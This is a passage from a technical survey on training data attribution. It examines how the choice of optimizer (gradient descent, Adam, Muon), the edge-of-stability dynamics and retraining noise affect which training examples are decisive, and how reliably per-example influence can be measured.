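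Exact derivatives also become unreliable over long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to the full training run of a language model with 86 million parameters. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each backward step. Over 30,518 steps that compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. No real difference between two training runs could grow that much, so over a run this long the derivative no longer describes what deleting an example would do. Limiting the derivative's size removed the overflow, but the scores were still close to useless for predicting the results of retraining, whereas scores for short windows of training predicted them well.

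## Theory: different optimizers can end with different decisive examples

Following one example through a long training run becomes unreliable, but for some problems we know from theorems where training ends, so the path matters less. The best understood case is linear classification with two classes. The model is a single vector $\theta$, and the sign of $\theta\cdot x$ gives the predicted class of an input $x$. To keep the formulas short, we flip the sign of every training input in the negative class, so that example $x_i$ is classified correctly when $\theta\cdot x_i > 0$. The data are separable if some $\theta$ classifies every example correctly.

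The theorems use the logistic loss or the exponential loss. The second is simpler:

$$L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\theta\cdot x_i}.$$

On separable data this loss has no minimum, because scaling up a $\theta$ that classifies every example correctly always lowers it. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can converge. The direction alone determines the predicted classes, since scaling $\theta$ doesn't change the sign of any output.

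### Margins and support vectors

The margin of $\theta$ under a norm is the score of its worst-classified example, divided by the size of $\theta$:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i\, \theta\cdot x_i}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The two norms that matter most here are the Euclidean length and the max-norm, which is the largest absolute entry of $\theta$. Each has its own maximum-margin direction, and the support vectors are the examples that have the smallest margin in that direction.

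Only support vectors can determine the limit. Example $x_i$ contributes $\frac{1}{n}e^{-\theta\cdot x_i}x_i$ to the downhill direction. Suppose $\theta = su$, with the direction $u$ fixed and $s$ growing. If an example's score $u\cdot x_i$ exceeds the lowest score by 0.1, its weight relative to the lowest-scoring example is $e^{-0.1s}$, which goes to zero as $s$ grows.

The maximum-margin problem, which is to find the smallest $\theta$ with $\theta\cdot x_i\ge1$ for every example, leads to the same conclusion. Because the problem is convex, if its solution is unique, removing a constraint that holds with strict inequality there does not change it. If an optimizer always ends at that solution, the leave-one-out effect on the limiting direction is exactly zero for every example that is not a support vector. A support vector can also have zero effect, for instance when the data contain a second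 copy of it.

### Where gradient descent and Adam end

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent tends to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) gives the conditions: the result holds for almost all separable data sets, from any starting point and with any bounded learning rate. Momentum does not change the limit, as Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?*

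Full-batch Adam tends to the largest max-norm margin instead. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove this for $\beta_1\le\beta_2$ and no stabilizing constant $\epsilon$. They assume that every entry of the first gradient is nonzero and that the learning rate decays to zero slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. They also need a technical condition that learning rates proportional to $t^{-a}$ with $0<a\le1$ satisfy. If several directions tie for the largest margin, the theorem guarantees convergence to that margin but not to a particular direction.

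The difference arises because Adam's late steps resemble the sign of the gradient, while gradient descent adds up the gradients themselves. The limit of gradient descent is therefore a weighted sum of the support vectors.

### One data set, two decisive examples

None of these papers works through the following case. Take two positive examples,

$$P = (2.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.05), \qquad Q = (1.5,\ 1,\ -0.05),$$

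and ask how the trained model classifies the query $(0,0,1)$. The answer is the sign of the third entry of $\theta$.

With Q as the only example, the best Euclidean direction is along Q, with a margin of 1.80. P scores higher in that direction, at 1.88, so adding P does not change the best direction, and Q is the only support vector. Under the max-norm, the entries of $\theta$ must lie between −1 and 1, so P can score at most $2.2+0.1+0.05=2.35$. Only $\theta=(1,1,1)$ achieves this, and Q scores higher there, at 2.45, so P is the only support vector.

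| Training data | Limit of gradient descent | Query | Limit of full-batch Adam | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | (0.83, 0.55, −0.03) | negative | (1, 1, 1) | positive |
| Without P | (0.83, 0.55, −0.03) | negative | (1, 1, −1) | negative |
| Without Q | (1.00, 0.05, 0.02) | positive | (1, 1, 1) | positive |

The models trained with gradient descent and Adam give different answers to the query. Deleting Q would reverse the gradient descent model's answer, and deleting P would reverse the Adam model's. In each case, the other deletion has no effect. A score that depends only on the data, the model and the loss would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two runs.

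The small third coordinate is necessary. Without it, P would still be the only max-norm support vector, but deleting P would leave Adam's limit at $(1,1)$, because training on Q alone gives the same limit. Max-norm solutions often lie at a corner of a cube, and a corner can stay optimal when the data change. Deleting an example under Adam may therefore leave the limit unchanged or make it jump to another corner.

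Gradient descent approaches its limit very slowly. When training starts at zero with the exponential loss, the parameters can be written as $\theta = aQ + bP$, where $b$ levels off at about 1.7 while $a$ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. After a million steps at a learning rate of 1, $a$ is about 3.3 and $b$ about 1.1, so P still supplies a quarter of the total weight. Deleting P would change the ratio of the second entry of $\theta$ to the first from about 0.46 to 0.67. It would take more than $10^{24}$ steps for $a$ to reach ten times $b$. The query gets its limiting class long before that, but P's effect on the rest of the classifier is far from zero in any feasible run. Adam gets close to its limit sooner. Zhang and colleagues show that its margin approaches the maximum at a polynomial rate for learning rates proportional to $t^{-c}$ with $c<1$.

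### Adam on one example at a time

Small batches can change the limit of Adam but not that of SGD. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) study Adam without $\epsilon$ when it processes one example per step in a fixed cycle. They prove that it reaches the largest Euclidean margin on some data sets.

The explanation lies in the second moment. Full-batch Adam averages the squares of the total gradient, whereas one-at-a-time Adam averages the squares of the individual gradients. Late in training the parameters' direction barely changes during an epoch. If $\beta_2$ is close to 1, the second moment then gives every example in the epoch nearly equal weight, and the steps of the epoch add up to a multiple of

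$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i} \big(\nabla\ell(\theta, x_i)\big)^2}},$$

with the square, root and division separate for each parameter. Baek and colleagues use this expression as the update of a simpler algorithm, AdamProxy, which has no memory.

Suppose that within each example all entries have the same absolute value, as in

$$(1,1,1,1),\quad (2,2,2,-2),\quad (3,3,-3,-3),\quad (4,-4,4,-4).$$

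The denominator is then the same for every parameter, so the proxy moves straight along the gradient. For such data, Baek and colleagues prove that one-at-a-time Adam itself reaches the Euclidean limit for any $\beta_1\le\beta_2$. They assume that the loss goes to zero and that the learning rate decays as $t^{-a}$ with $2/3 < a \le 1$. The proof does not need $\beta_2$ close to 1, because an epoch of Adam on these data is approximately a step of gradient descent with bounded positive weights on the examples.

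Batch size can therefore change which examples are decisive. In this data set, the Euclidean solution has the first, third and fourth examples as support vectors. The largest max-norm margin is 3, and the first and third examples alone are enough to rule out anything higher. Removing the fourth would leave that maximum at 3 but move the Euclidean solution. (Several directions tie for the max-norm maximum here, so full-batch Adam's direction might still move.)

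For general data, the proxy's limit solves a problem that refers to its own solution. Give each example a weight $c_i\ge0$, with the weights summing to 1, and minimize

$$\frac12\sum_k \theta_k^2\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2\,x_{i,k}^2} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta\cdot x_i\ge1 \text{ for all } i.$$

The solution is a weighted sum of the support vectors, rescaled for each parameter, and its weights must be proportional to the $c_i$ that defined the problem. The support vectors therefore determine both the margin and how the algorithm measures the size of $\theta$. A solution that meets this proportionality condition is a fixed point. Baek and colleagues prove that such a fixed point exists and that the proxy's limit is one, assuming that the parameters and updates converge in direction and that the support vectors are linearly independent.

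If there is only one support vector, the solution is the vector of its signs, which is a corner of the cube. For P and Q, the corner $(1,1,1)$ is therefore a possible limit, and P is the decisive example there. There are also two other fixed points, each with both P and Q as support vectors. The theorem alone does not determine which of the three a given run will reach.

In experiments on ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam, processing one example at a time, ended at the fixed point that Baek and colleagues had calculated rather than at either classical solution. Larger batches brought it closer to the max-norm solution. With $\beta_2=0.95$, changing $\beta_1$ made no difference, but lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.5 or 0.1 moved the result away from the predicted direction.

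By contrast, Baek and colleagues prove that Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients, comes within any chosen distance $\delta$ of the largest max-norm margin at every batch size if its momentum coefficient is close enough to 1. For small $\delta$, a sufficient condition is that the coefficient's distance from 1 is below $\delta/(2Dk(k-1))$, where $k$ is the number of batches per epoch and $D$ is the largest one-norm of any example. This condition is strict, since for 1,000 batches the limit is about $\delta/(2{,}000{,}000\,D)$, but a coefficient of 0.99 was enough in the ten-point experiment.

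*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) extends this kind of result to randomly reshuffled batches and to other optimizers, including Muon, which updates whole weight matrices and sets all the nonzero singular values of each update to 1. With momentum, these methods approach the full-batch margin, and the gap shrinks as the batch grows or the momentum coefficient approaches 1. The paper also constructs data on which training without momentum fails to classify every example correctly when there is more than one batch per epoch.

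### From linear models to networks

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the theory to networks whose output is multiplied by $c^L$ when all parameters are multiplied by $c$. Examples include deep linear networks and squared-ReLU networks without bias terms. For these networks, gradient descent with momentum is associated with the Euclidean margin, Adam and Signum with the max-norm margin, and Muon with a margin that uses the largest singular value in any layer as the parameter norm.

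The theorems concern full-batch training in continuous time, with a learning rate that decays faster than $t^{1/L-1}$ but still has an infinite sum. They assume the parameters converge in direction to a classifier with a positive margin. Gronich and Vardi tested the prediction on two-layer networks that classified 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd. Each family of optimizers reached the largest margin of its own kind, even with the ordinary ReLU, which the main theorems do not cover.

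The conclusion is weaker for individual examples. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, in which only support vectors have nonzero weight. However, the problem is no longer convex, and many points may satisfy those conditions. If we delete an example that is not a support vector, the old limit still satisfies them, but retraining may end at a different point, so the leave-one-out effect is no longer guaranteed to be zero.

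### Details that change the limit

The learning rate schedule also matters. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that with a constant or slowly decaying learning rate, Adam on deep linear networks maximizes a Euclidean margin whose weights depend on early gradients, rather than a fixed margin of the usual kind. For a constant rate, this applies to networks with more than two layers. In these settings, the loss falls so fast that the gradients shrink faster than old gradients decay out of Adam's second-moment estimate. Early gradients therefore permanently fix the relative sizes of the estimate's entries, which weight the margin.

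In their construction, a data set of two examples always has the same single support vector, but different starting points lead to a continuous range of limiting directions. So an example that isn't a support vector could still affect the limit by producing large gradients early on. This resembles the spike that held back later examples, except that this effect is permanent.

The stabilizing constant $\epsilon$ eventually makes Adam behave like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes for small $\epsilon$ in full-batch training. With a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the updates become nearly proportional to the gradient after a number of steps of order $(\log\frac1\epsilon)^2$. The classifier is then still close to the max-norm solution, and reaching a given Euclidean margin larger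 than that solution's takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. In their experiments with $\epsilon=10^{-11}$, 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained after the updates had become nearly proportional to the gradient. The decisive example would therefore change from P to Q within a single, very long run.

Muon has a similar weakness. Its usual implementation divides the update matrix by its norm plus a small constant, then approximates the singular-value step with five rounds of a polynomial. Once gradients are far below that constant, the operation is close to multiplication by a fixed number. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that on separable linear problems this version ends at the Euclidean solution if its constant learning rate is small enough, while Muon with an exact singular-value step does not. Two implementations of Muon can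 therefore have different support vectors in the limit.

### Language models trained for one pass

These limits do not identify the decisive examples in a language model's pretraining data. In the limits, only support vectors remain decisive, because training revisits every example repeatedly and the gradients of well-classified examples fade. In a single pass, each example is used once, with whatever gradient it has at that moment. A text that appears early can therefore have a large effect on the model, even if the finished model finds it easy.

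The other conditions fail too. The same opening words continue differently in different documents, so no model can bring the loss on all of them to zero. Weight decay keeps the parameters bounded, so in the linear model no example's weight $e^{-\theta\cdot x_i}$ would ever vanish. For AdamW, Gronich and Vardi cite a result that ties the limit to minimizing the loss under a bound on the max-norm. Most networks in use are also not homogeneous, and whether Adam and Muon have comparable limits on them is an open question.

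Fine-tuning for many epochs on a small data set comes closer to the theory, especially if the model fits nearly every example. But gradient descent on P and Q converges slowly, so even in this setting, examples that aren't support vectors may still have a large effect when training stops. An attribution method has to estimate that effect for the run's actual length, batch size and learning rate schedule.

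## Experiments that test whether modified losses describe real training

Real training runs stop long before they reach the limits in these theorems, so modified losses remain the main theoretical account of what an optimizer adds to training at ordinary learning rates. Experiments can test this account, because if large steps shape a model by adding a penalty on gradients, then small steps on a loss that already contains the penalty should produce a similar model.

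### Adding the penalty to the loss

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, using six widths and seven learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.5. Among the networks that fitted the training data exactly, those trained with larger learning rates tended to have smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. But changing the learning rate affects more than the gradient penalty, so they also added the penalty explicitly while training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. Test accuracy rose by more than 12%. Because they were free to choose the penalty's strength, this result shows that penalizing gradients can help, but it doesn't show that large steps act through a penalty of the predicted size.

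Smith and colleagues compared the sizes. They trained a Wide-ResNet, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32 and no momentum. On the ordinary loss, test accuracy peaked at a learning rate of $2^{-6}$, about 0.016. In a second set of runs they fixed the learning rate at $2^{-9}$, an eighth of that, and added the term

$$\frac{\tau}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\nabla L_k\|^2$$

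with various strengths $\tau$. According to the theory, $\tau$ should play the part of the learning rate, and accuracy did peak at $\tau = 2^{-6}$. All the reported settings are powers of two, so the match is good to within a factor of about two. The penalty also removed much of the reason for taking large steps. Without it, the learning rate with the best test accuracy was 16 times the one with the best training accuracy, and with it the two were equal.

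Another possible explanation is the randomness of small batches. To separate the two, Smith and colleagues took $n$ short steps on each batch before moving to the next. With total movement per batch held fixed, this leaves the randomness about the same but divides the predicted penalty by $n$. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with sixteen, although the sixteen-step runs made sixteen times as many updates. This is good evidence that step size matters, but weaker evidence for the penalty, because the sixteen-step runs also became unstable at shorter steps, and stability may be part of the explanation.

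### A 2026 test that includes Adam

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as products linked when people buy them together. In *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026) split the nodes at random into batches and train on each batch in turn, keeping only the edges between nodes in the same batch. The missing edges alter the loss, and the successive updates add the penalty on disagreement between batches. To separate these effects, a control computes the same batch gradients but combines them into a single update, which removes the penalty and keeps the altered loss.

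| Test accuracy on a product graph | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 72.0% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| Random batches, one combined update | 70.9% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Random batches, one update each | 77.7% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

Separate updates add 6.8 points under SGD and 5.8 with momentum, but only 0.1 under Adam, which is within the margin of error. Nearly all of Adam's gain over full-graph training comes from the altered loss. Wang, Vaysse and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that the mechanism persists qualitatively under Adam, and they leave the theory for future work. The near-zero effect is less surprising given Cattaneo and Shigida's calculation that the sign of Adam's memory term depends on batch size.

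Some of the SGD gain may instead be ordinary training progress, because separate updates give several steps per epoch where the control takes one. The study also compares random batches with other sampling methods and attributes the success of random batches partly to an unusually small penalty term. It therefore credits the penalty's presence in one comparison and its small size in the other. Both explanations may be right, but test accuracy alone cannot establish that.

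### Where the small-step expansion fails

The loss $\frac12Sx^2$, with one parameter $x$ and curvature $S$, shows what happens to the modified loss when the learning rate $\eta$ times the curvature is not small. A step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta S$. Gradient flow for time $\eta$ multiplies it by $e^{-\eta S}$ on the original loss and by $e^{-\eta S-(\eta S)^2/2}$ on the modified loss.

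| $\eta S$ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1.9 | −0.900 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| 2.1 | −1.100 | 0.122 | 0.014 |

The modified flow's exponent consists of the first two terms of the series for $\ln(1-\eta S)$, and that series diverges once $\eta S$ reaches 1. When $\eta S$ exceeds 1, each gradient descent step jumps across the minimum, which no smooth path along a line can do. When $\eta S$ exceeds 2, gradient descent diverges, but the modified loss predicts even faster convergence than gradient flow. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, derives a flow with complex numbers that matches gradient descent exactly on quadratic losses, including its oscillations.

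Neural networks do reach this regime. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) followed a small vision transformer trained on the full batch at a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$. Its sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rose for about 2,900 steps until it reached $2/\eta = 200$. The parameters then swung back and forth along the direction of highest curvature, further each time, and the loss rose. But training did not diverge. The sharpness dropped below 200, the swings shrank, and the cycle began again, while the loss kept falling over the long run. A 2021 paper had named this pattern the edge of stability.

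Cohen and colleagues also tested Barrett and Dherin's modified loss by comparing paths through parameter space, which is a more direct test than comparing accuracies. For a small image classifier below the edge of stability, the modified flow stayed slightly closer to gradient descent's path than gradient flow did, though both were close. At the edge, both flows drifted away from that path, and most of the total gap between gradient descent and gradient flow arose there.

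### Central flows

The explanation for why training survives needs a third-order expansion of the loss. Let $\bar\theta$ be the parameters averaged over a short stretch of training, $e$ the steepest direction, and $x$ the current displacement along it. The gradient is then

$$\nabla L(\bar\theta + xe) \approx \nabla L(\bar\theta) + xS\,e + \tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta).$$

The middle term produces the swings. The last term points towards higher sharpness, so a step against the gradient lowers the sharpness, and does so more strongly when the swings are wide. Over time, $x$ averages to zero but $x^2$ does not. Writing $V$ for its average and counting time in steps, Cohen and colleagues obtain the central flow

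$$\frac{d\bar\theta}{dt} = -\eta\Big[\nabla L + \tfrac12V\,\nabla S\Big], \qquad V = \frac{-2\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla S}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

Only this value of $V$ holds the sharpness at $2/\eta$ when the loss gradient would otherwise raise it. When the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, $V$ is zero and the central flow is plain gradient flow. When the curvature reaches $2/\eta$ in several directions at once, a matrix replaces $V$.

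Substituting $V$ into the equation removes the component of $\nabla L$ along $\nabla S$. The learning rate thus affects the path by keeping the flow out of the region where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, and otherwise only sets how fast the flow moves. The derivation is informal, but the flow stayed close to real full-batch training for several kinds of small network, most of them trained on about 1,000 examples. It was less accurate at very large learning rates and sometimes with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

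The edge of stability also offers a different explanation for the explicit-penalty experiments. With an added penalty of $\frac{\tau}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$, gradient descent on $\frac12Sx^2$ becomes unstable once the curvature exceeds

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+4\tau/\eta}-1}{\tau},$$

which is below $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.04$, and its sharpness levelled off near 78, not 200. At Smith and colleagues' settings, the same formula lowers the limit from 1,024 to about 304, compared with 128 for large steps on the ordinary loss. The formula is for full batches, so these last figures are only a rough guide to their runs. Still, the added penalty may have improved accuracy by keeping the network out of sharp regions. Cohen and colleagues conjecture that following the penalized flow accurately, without this side effect, would bring no improvement in accuracy.

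### Small batches and adaptive optimizers

With small batches, the sharpness of the full loss settles below $2/\eta$. Andreyev and Beneventano found in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) that the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, hovers around $2/\eta$ at every batch size.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the full-batch sharpness is lower. Batch noise widens the swings, and wider swings push the sharpness down. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the batch gradient along $e$. If the sharpness is $2/\eta-\Delta$, each step multiplies $V$ by about $1-2\eta\Delta$ and adds $\eta^2s^2$. The two effects balance when

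$$\Delta = \frac{\eta\,s^2}{2V}.$$

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness settled at 208 with the full batch and 191 with batches of 50 in a fully connected network, and at 202 and 131 in a convolutional network. The formula predicts that the gap is inversely proportional to batch size. In the fully connected network, it was inversely proportional to batch size raised to the power 1.27. This supports the mechanism, though the predicted size of the gap depends heavily on quantities that are hard to measure.

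The formula also shows how single examples enter, a step that Liao and colleagues do not take. For batches much smaller than the data set,

$$s^2 \approx \frac{1}{bn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(e\cdot(g_i-\nabla L)\big)^2.$$

If one example's gradient deviates from the average along $e$ ten times as much as another's, it contributes a hundred times as much to this noise. A few unusual examples could therefore keep the model in a flatter region, and so change what it learns from all the others.

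For adaptive optimizers, the theory covers RMSProp, which is Adam without the first moment, trained on the full batch. Cohen and colleagues first treat a simplified version in which all parameters share one second moment $v$. Its edge lies at $\eta S/\sqrt v = 2$, and the swings can restore stability in two ways, by lowering $S$ or by raising $v$:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{1-\beta_2}{\beta_2}\Big[\|\nabla L\|^2 + S^2V - v\Big].$$

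At the edge of stability, the effective step size $\eta/\sqrt v$ averages $2/S$ whatever the values of $\eta$ and $\beta_2$. These settings change only $V$, and therefore the strength of the push towards flatter regions. A higher $\beta_2$ generally strengthens that push at small learning rates and weakens it at large ones. In the small-step theory of full-batch Adam, by contrast, a higher $\beta_2$ always favours larger gradients. Which prediction applies depends on whether the run is at the edge. Full-batch Adam also has an edge of stability, but these equations leave out its first moment.

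### Which predictions survive

Barrett and Dherin thought the learning rates at which their formula holds overlap substantially with those in common use. Smith and colleagues accepted that the expansion fails near instability and left open whether oscillations contribute to the benefit of small batches. Their broad predictions that larger steps and smaller batches lead SGD to flatter regions hold on both sides of the edge of stability.

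The formula is credible only while the learning rate times the sharpness stays well below 1. In Cohen and colleagues' vision transformer, this was true for at most part of the first 2,900 steps. Small batches do not necessarily make the product small enough, since it was still 1.3 for the convolutional network with batches of 50. Only a few directions may be that steep, and the expansion may hold along the rest, as Beneventano's analysis also suggests, but the penalty is weak there. Along a direction with curvature $\kappa$, it changes the gradient by a fraction $\eta\kappa/2$, or half a percent when $\eta\kappa = 0.01$. At the same effective learning rate, momentum of 0.9 would raise this to 9.5%, and Cohen and colleagues agree that the penalty may matter more with momentum. Oscillations in the steep directions also push the parameters along the flat ones, through $\nabla S$, and the modified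 loss has no term for this effect.

### What this means for a single example

These experiments compare accuracies, sharpness or paths, which all depend on the whole dataset. None of them removes an example and retrains, and two models can reach the same test accuracy because of different examples. Even a perfectly accurate average penalty would not determine how much each example contributed in a particular run, because an example's effect also depends on the batch order, as the earlier model with A and B showed.

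At the edge, the usual scores can also fail outright. Suppose that $\eta S = 2$, so that $x$ jumps to $-x$ at every step, and that the query's loss is $\frac12S_qx^2$. Each step leaves this loss unchanged. But TracIn multiplies the query's gradient, $S_qx$, by the step of $-2x$, and so at every step it records a fall of $2S_qx^2$, four times the query's loss.

Averaging out the swings removes this error but brings in another consideration. Since the central flow cancels the part of the gradient along $\nabla S$, it also cancels that part of each example's push. Suppose that $\nabla S$ points along the second of two parameters, and that the example and the query both have the gradient $(1, 3)$. Their dot product is 10, but only 1 of that moves the averaged parameters in a way that helps the query. (Deleting the example would also change $\nabla S$ slightly, which this calculation ignores.)

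Exact replays are also affected by the swings, which Cohen and colleagues describe as highly sensitive to initial conditions, and often chaotic when several directions are at the edge of stability. Dropping one example could therefore shift the timing of the swings and change the final parameters by as much as the width of a swing, even if the averaged path hardly moved. A leave-one-out experiment would probably give steadier results if it compared averaged parameters, or parameters after the learning rate has decayed. One could test the modified loss on individual examples by deleting the same example from a large-step run and from a small-step run with the explicit penalty, then checking whether the two models change in the same way.

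## Retraining experiments that measure each example's effect under different optimizers

Measuring what one example contributes requires comparing training runs that differ in that example. Ding and colleagues retrained in this way under SGD and under Adam, and the two resulting sets of data Shapley values had a correlation of only 0.058 (0.047 when calculated on ranks).

Their estimator, truncated Monte Carlo, comes from Ghorbani and Zou. It adds the examples one at a time in a random order, retrains after each addition, and credits each example with the resulting change in performance. It stops adding examples once the subset performs about as well as the full data set. Averaging these credits over many random orders approximates each example's Shapley value.

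These estimates contain noise, because the number of orders is finite and because retraining on the same subset gives a slightly different model each time. Noise lowers correlations. Suppose that each estimate is the true value plus independent noise, and that the variance of the noise is $\nu$ times the variance of the true values across examples. If the true values under the two optimizers have correlation $r$, the estimates have correlation

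$$\frac{r}{1+\nu}.$$

With $\nu = 16$, the estimates would correlate at 0.06 even if every example had the same value under SGD and Adam. With $\nu = 0.25$, an observed correlation of 0.06 would mean a true correlation of about 0.07. Repeating the estimate with the same optimizer and new random seeds would distinguish these cases, because $r$ is then 1 and the repeats correlate at $1/(1+\nu)$.

Ding and colleagues report no such repeat. They also do not name the model, the data set or the number of random orders for this test, so readers cannot estimate the noise from the set-up. The figure of 0.06 could therefore result from a very large effect of the optimizer, from very noisy estimates, or from both.

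### How much two runs of the same optimizer agree

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this kind of noise on three tasks in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They drew 300 or 400 random halves of each training set and retrained on every half with 20 or 40 seeds. The signal is the variance of a query's average output across halves, and the noise is the variance of its output across seeds for the same half. The results give a baseline for comparing optimizers but don't compare them, because each task used only one optimizer.

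| Task | Optimizer | Noise ratio $\nu$ | Expected correlation between two single-seed repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs | SGD with momentum | 3.43 | 0.23 |
| BERT on question answering (QNLI) | SGD | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | AdamW | 0.39 | 0.72 |

The last column is $1/(1+\nu)$. On CIFAR-10, the results of two rounds of retraining with the same optimizer would barely agree on which halves of the data help with a query. The noise is lower for BERT and GPT-2, probably largely because they start from pretrained parameters.

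The effect of a single example is far harder to measure than the effect of a random half of the training set. If the effects of $n$ examples add up, the variance of their total across random halves is about $n/4$ times the variance of the individual effects. GPT-2 had 4,656 training chunks, so the noise ratio for deleting one chunk would be about $0.39 \times 4{,}656/4$, or 450. One would have to average about 450 retrainings per chunk to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. For one CIFAR-10 image, the figure would be about 43,000. Vary and colleagues do not make this calculation, and real effects do not add up exactly, but the order of magnitude is enough to explain why retraining once without an example reveals so little about its effect.

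Shapley estimates average over many subsets, including small ones, where one example makes a bigger difference. Ding and colleagues' estimates may therefore be much less noisy than one would expect from these figures, but only a repeat with new seeds could confirm this.

Noise also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. When researchers compare a method's scores with the average of $R$ retrainings per subset, noise in the retrainings multiplies the correlation by $1/\sqrt{1+\nu/R}$. On CIFAR-10, this factor is 0.77 even with the customary five seeds. Vary and colleagues show that two seeds per subset are enough to estimate $\nu$ and correct for it. A comparison between optimizers could use a similar correction, dividing the correlation between SGD and Adam by the geometric mean of the two same-optimizer correlations.

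### Effects on a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the randomness of training changes what an example's influence means, whereas averaging over seeds treats it as noise to remove. Because the starting parameters and the batches are random, a data set determines a probability distribution over trained models. An example's influence is then the difference between the distributions with and without it, and researchers have to choose which difference to measure.

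An example's effect is usually measured by the change in the mean across retrained models. Other measures are the change in the variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the example with the largest effect can depend on the measure. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions much more spread out.

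The right measure of an example's effect depends on how the developer plans to train. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, imagine two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so the mean effect is the same. A developer who will retrain only once should remove the first, but one who will train many models and keep the best gains more from removing the second.

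Panda and colleagues also found that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a method based on random projections of gradients) changed considerably with the order of the data. In one test on handwritten digits, they swapped only the first two images of one class. The image that originally came first scored high before the swap and much lower after it. Some of this variation reflects real differences, because an example's effect in a particular run depends on when it appears, but the variation is a problem for anyone trying to predict the next run.

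Mlodozeniec and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the old criticism that influence functions fail to predict leave-one-out retraining. They write that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Deleting one example from a large data set shifts the distribution of models only slightly, and detecting the shift takes many runs. A method can predict the shift correctly even if its predictions have almost no correlation with the outcome of a single retraining run.

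None of these studies tests whether deleting an example shifts the distribution of SGD-trained models in the same way as it shifts the distribution of Adam-trained models. An example might have the same mean effect under both optimizers but make training more repeatable under only one.

### When influence functions still apply

The classical derivation of influence functions assumes a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that something close to the formula holds without that assumption. They follow SGD while slightly reducing the weight of an example $z$ throughout training, and calculate the rate at which the final parameters respond. The learning rate must decay at a suitable speed, and the parameters must stay bounded and settle at a local minimum $\theta^*$. At such minima, the gradient of $z$ must have no component along flat directions, and the nonzero curvatures must not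 be arbitrarily small. With some further conditions on smoothness and on how fast gradient flow converges, the response tends to

$$H^{+}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, z) + \text{a component along flat directions},$$

where $H^+$ inverts the Hessian along curved directions and ignores flat ones.

The first term is the influence function. It contains no learning rates or batch order, so along curved directions the history of the run matters only through the minimum it reached. The second term does depend on that history, but it made little practical difference on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The two calculations reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the query gradients had only a tiny component along flat directions.

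The theorem covers SGD, but SOURCE's formula for Adam behaves similarly because a fixed preconditioner also drops out along steep directions after enough steps. The optimizer should therefore matter less after long training if SGD and Adam reach similar minima. They often do not, and the theorem does not predict which minimum a run will reach.

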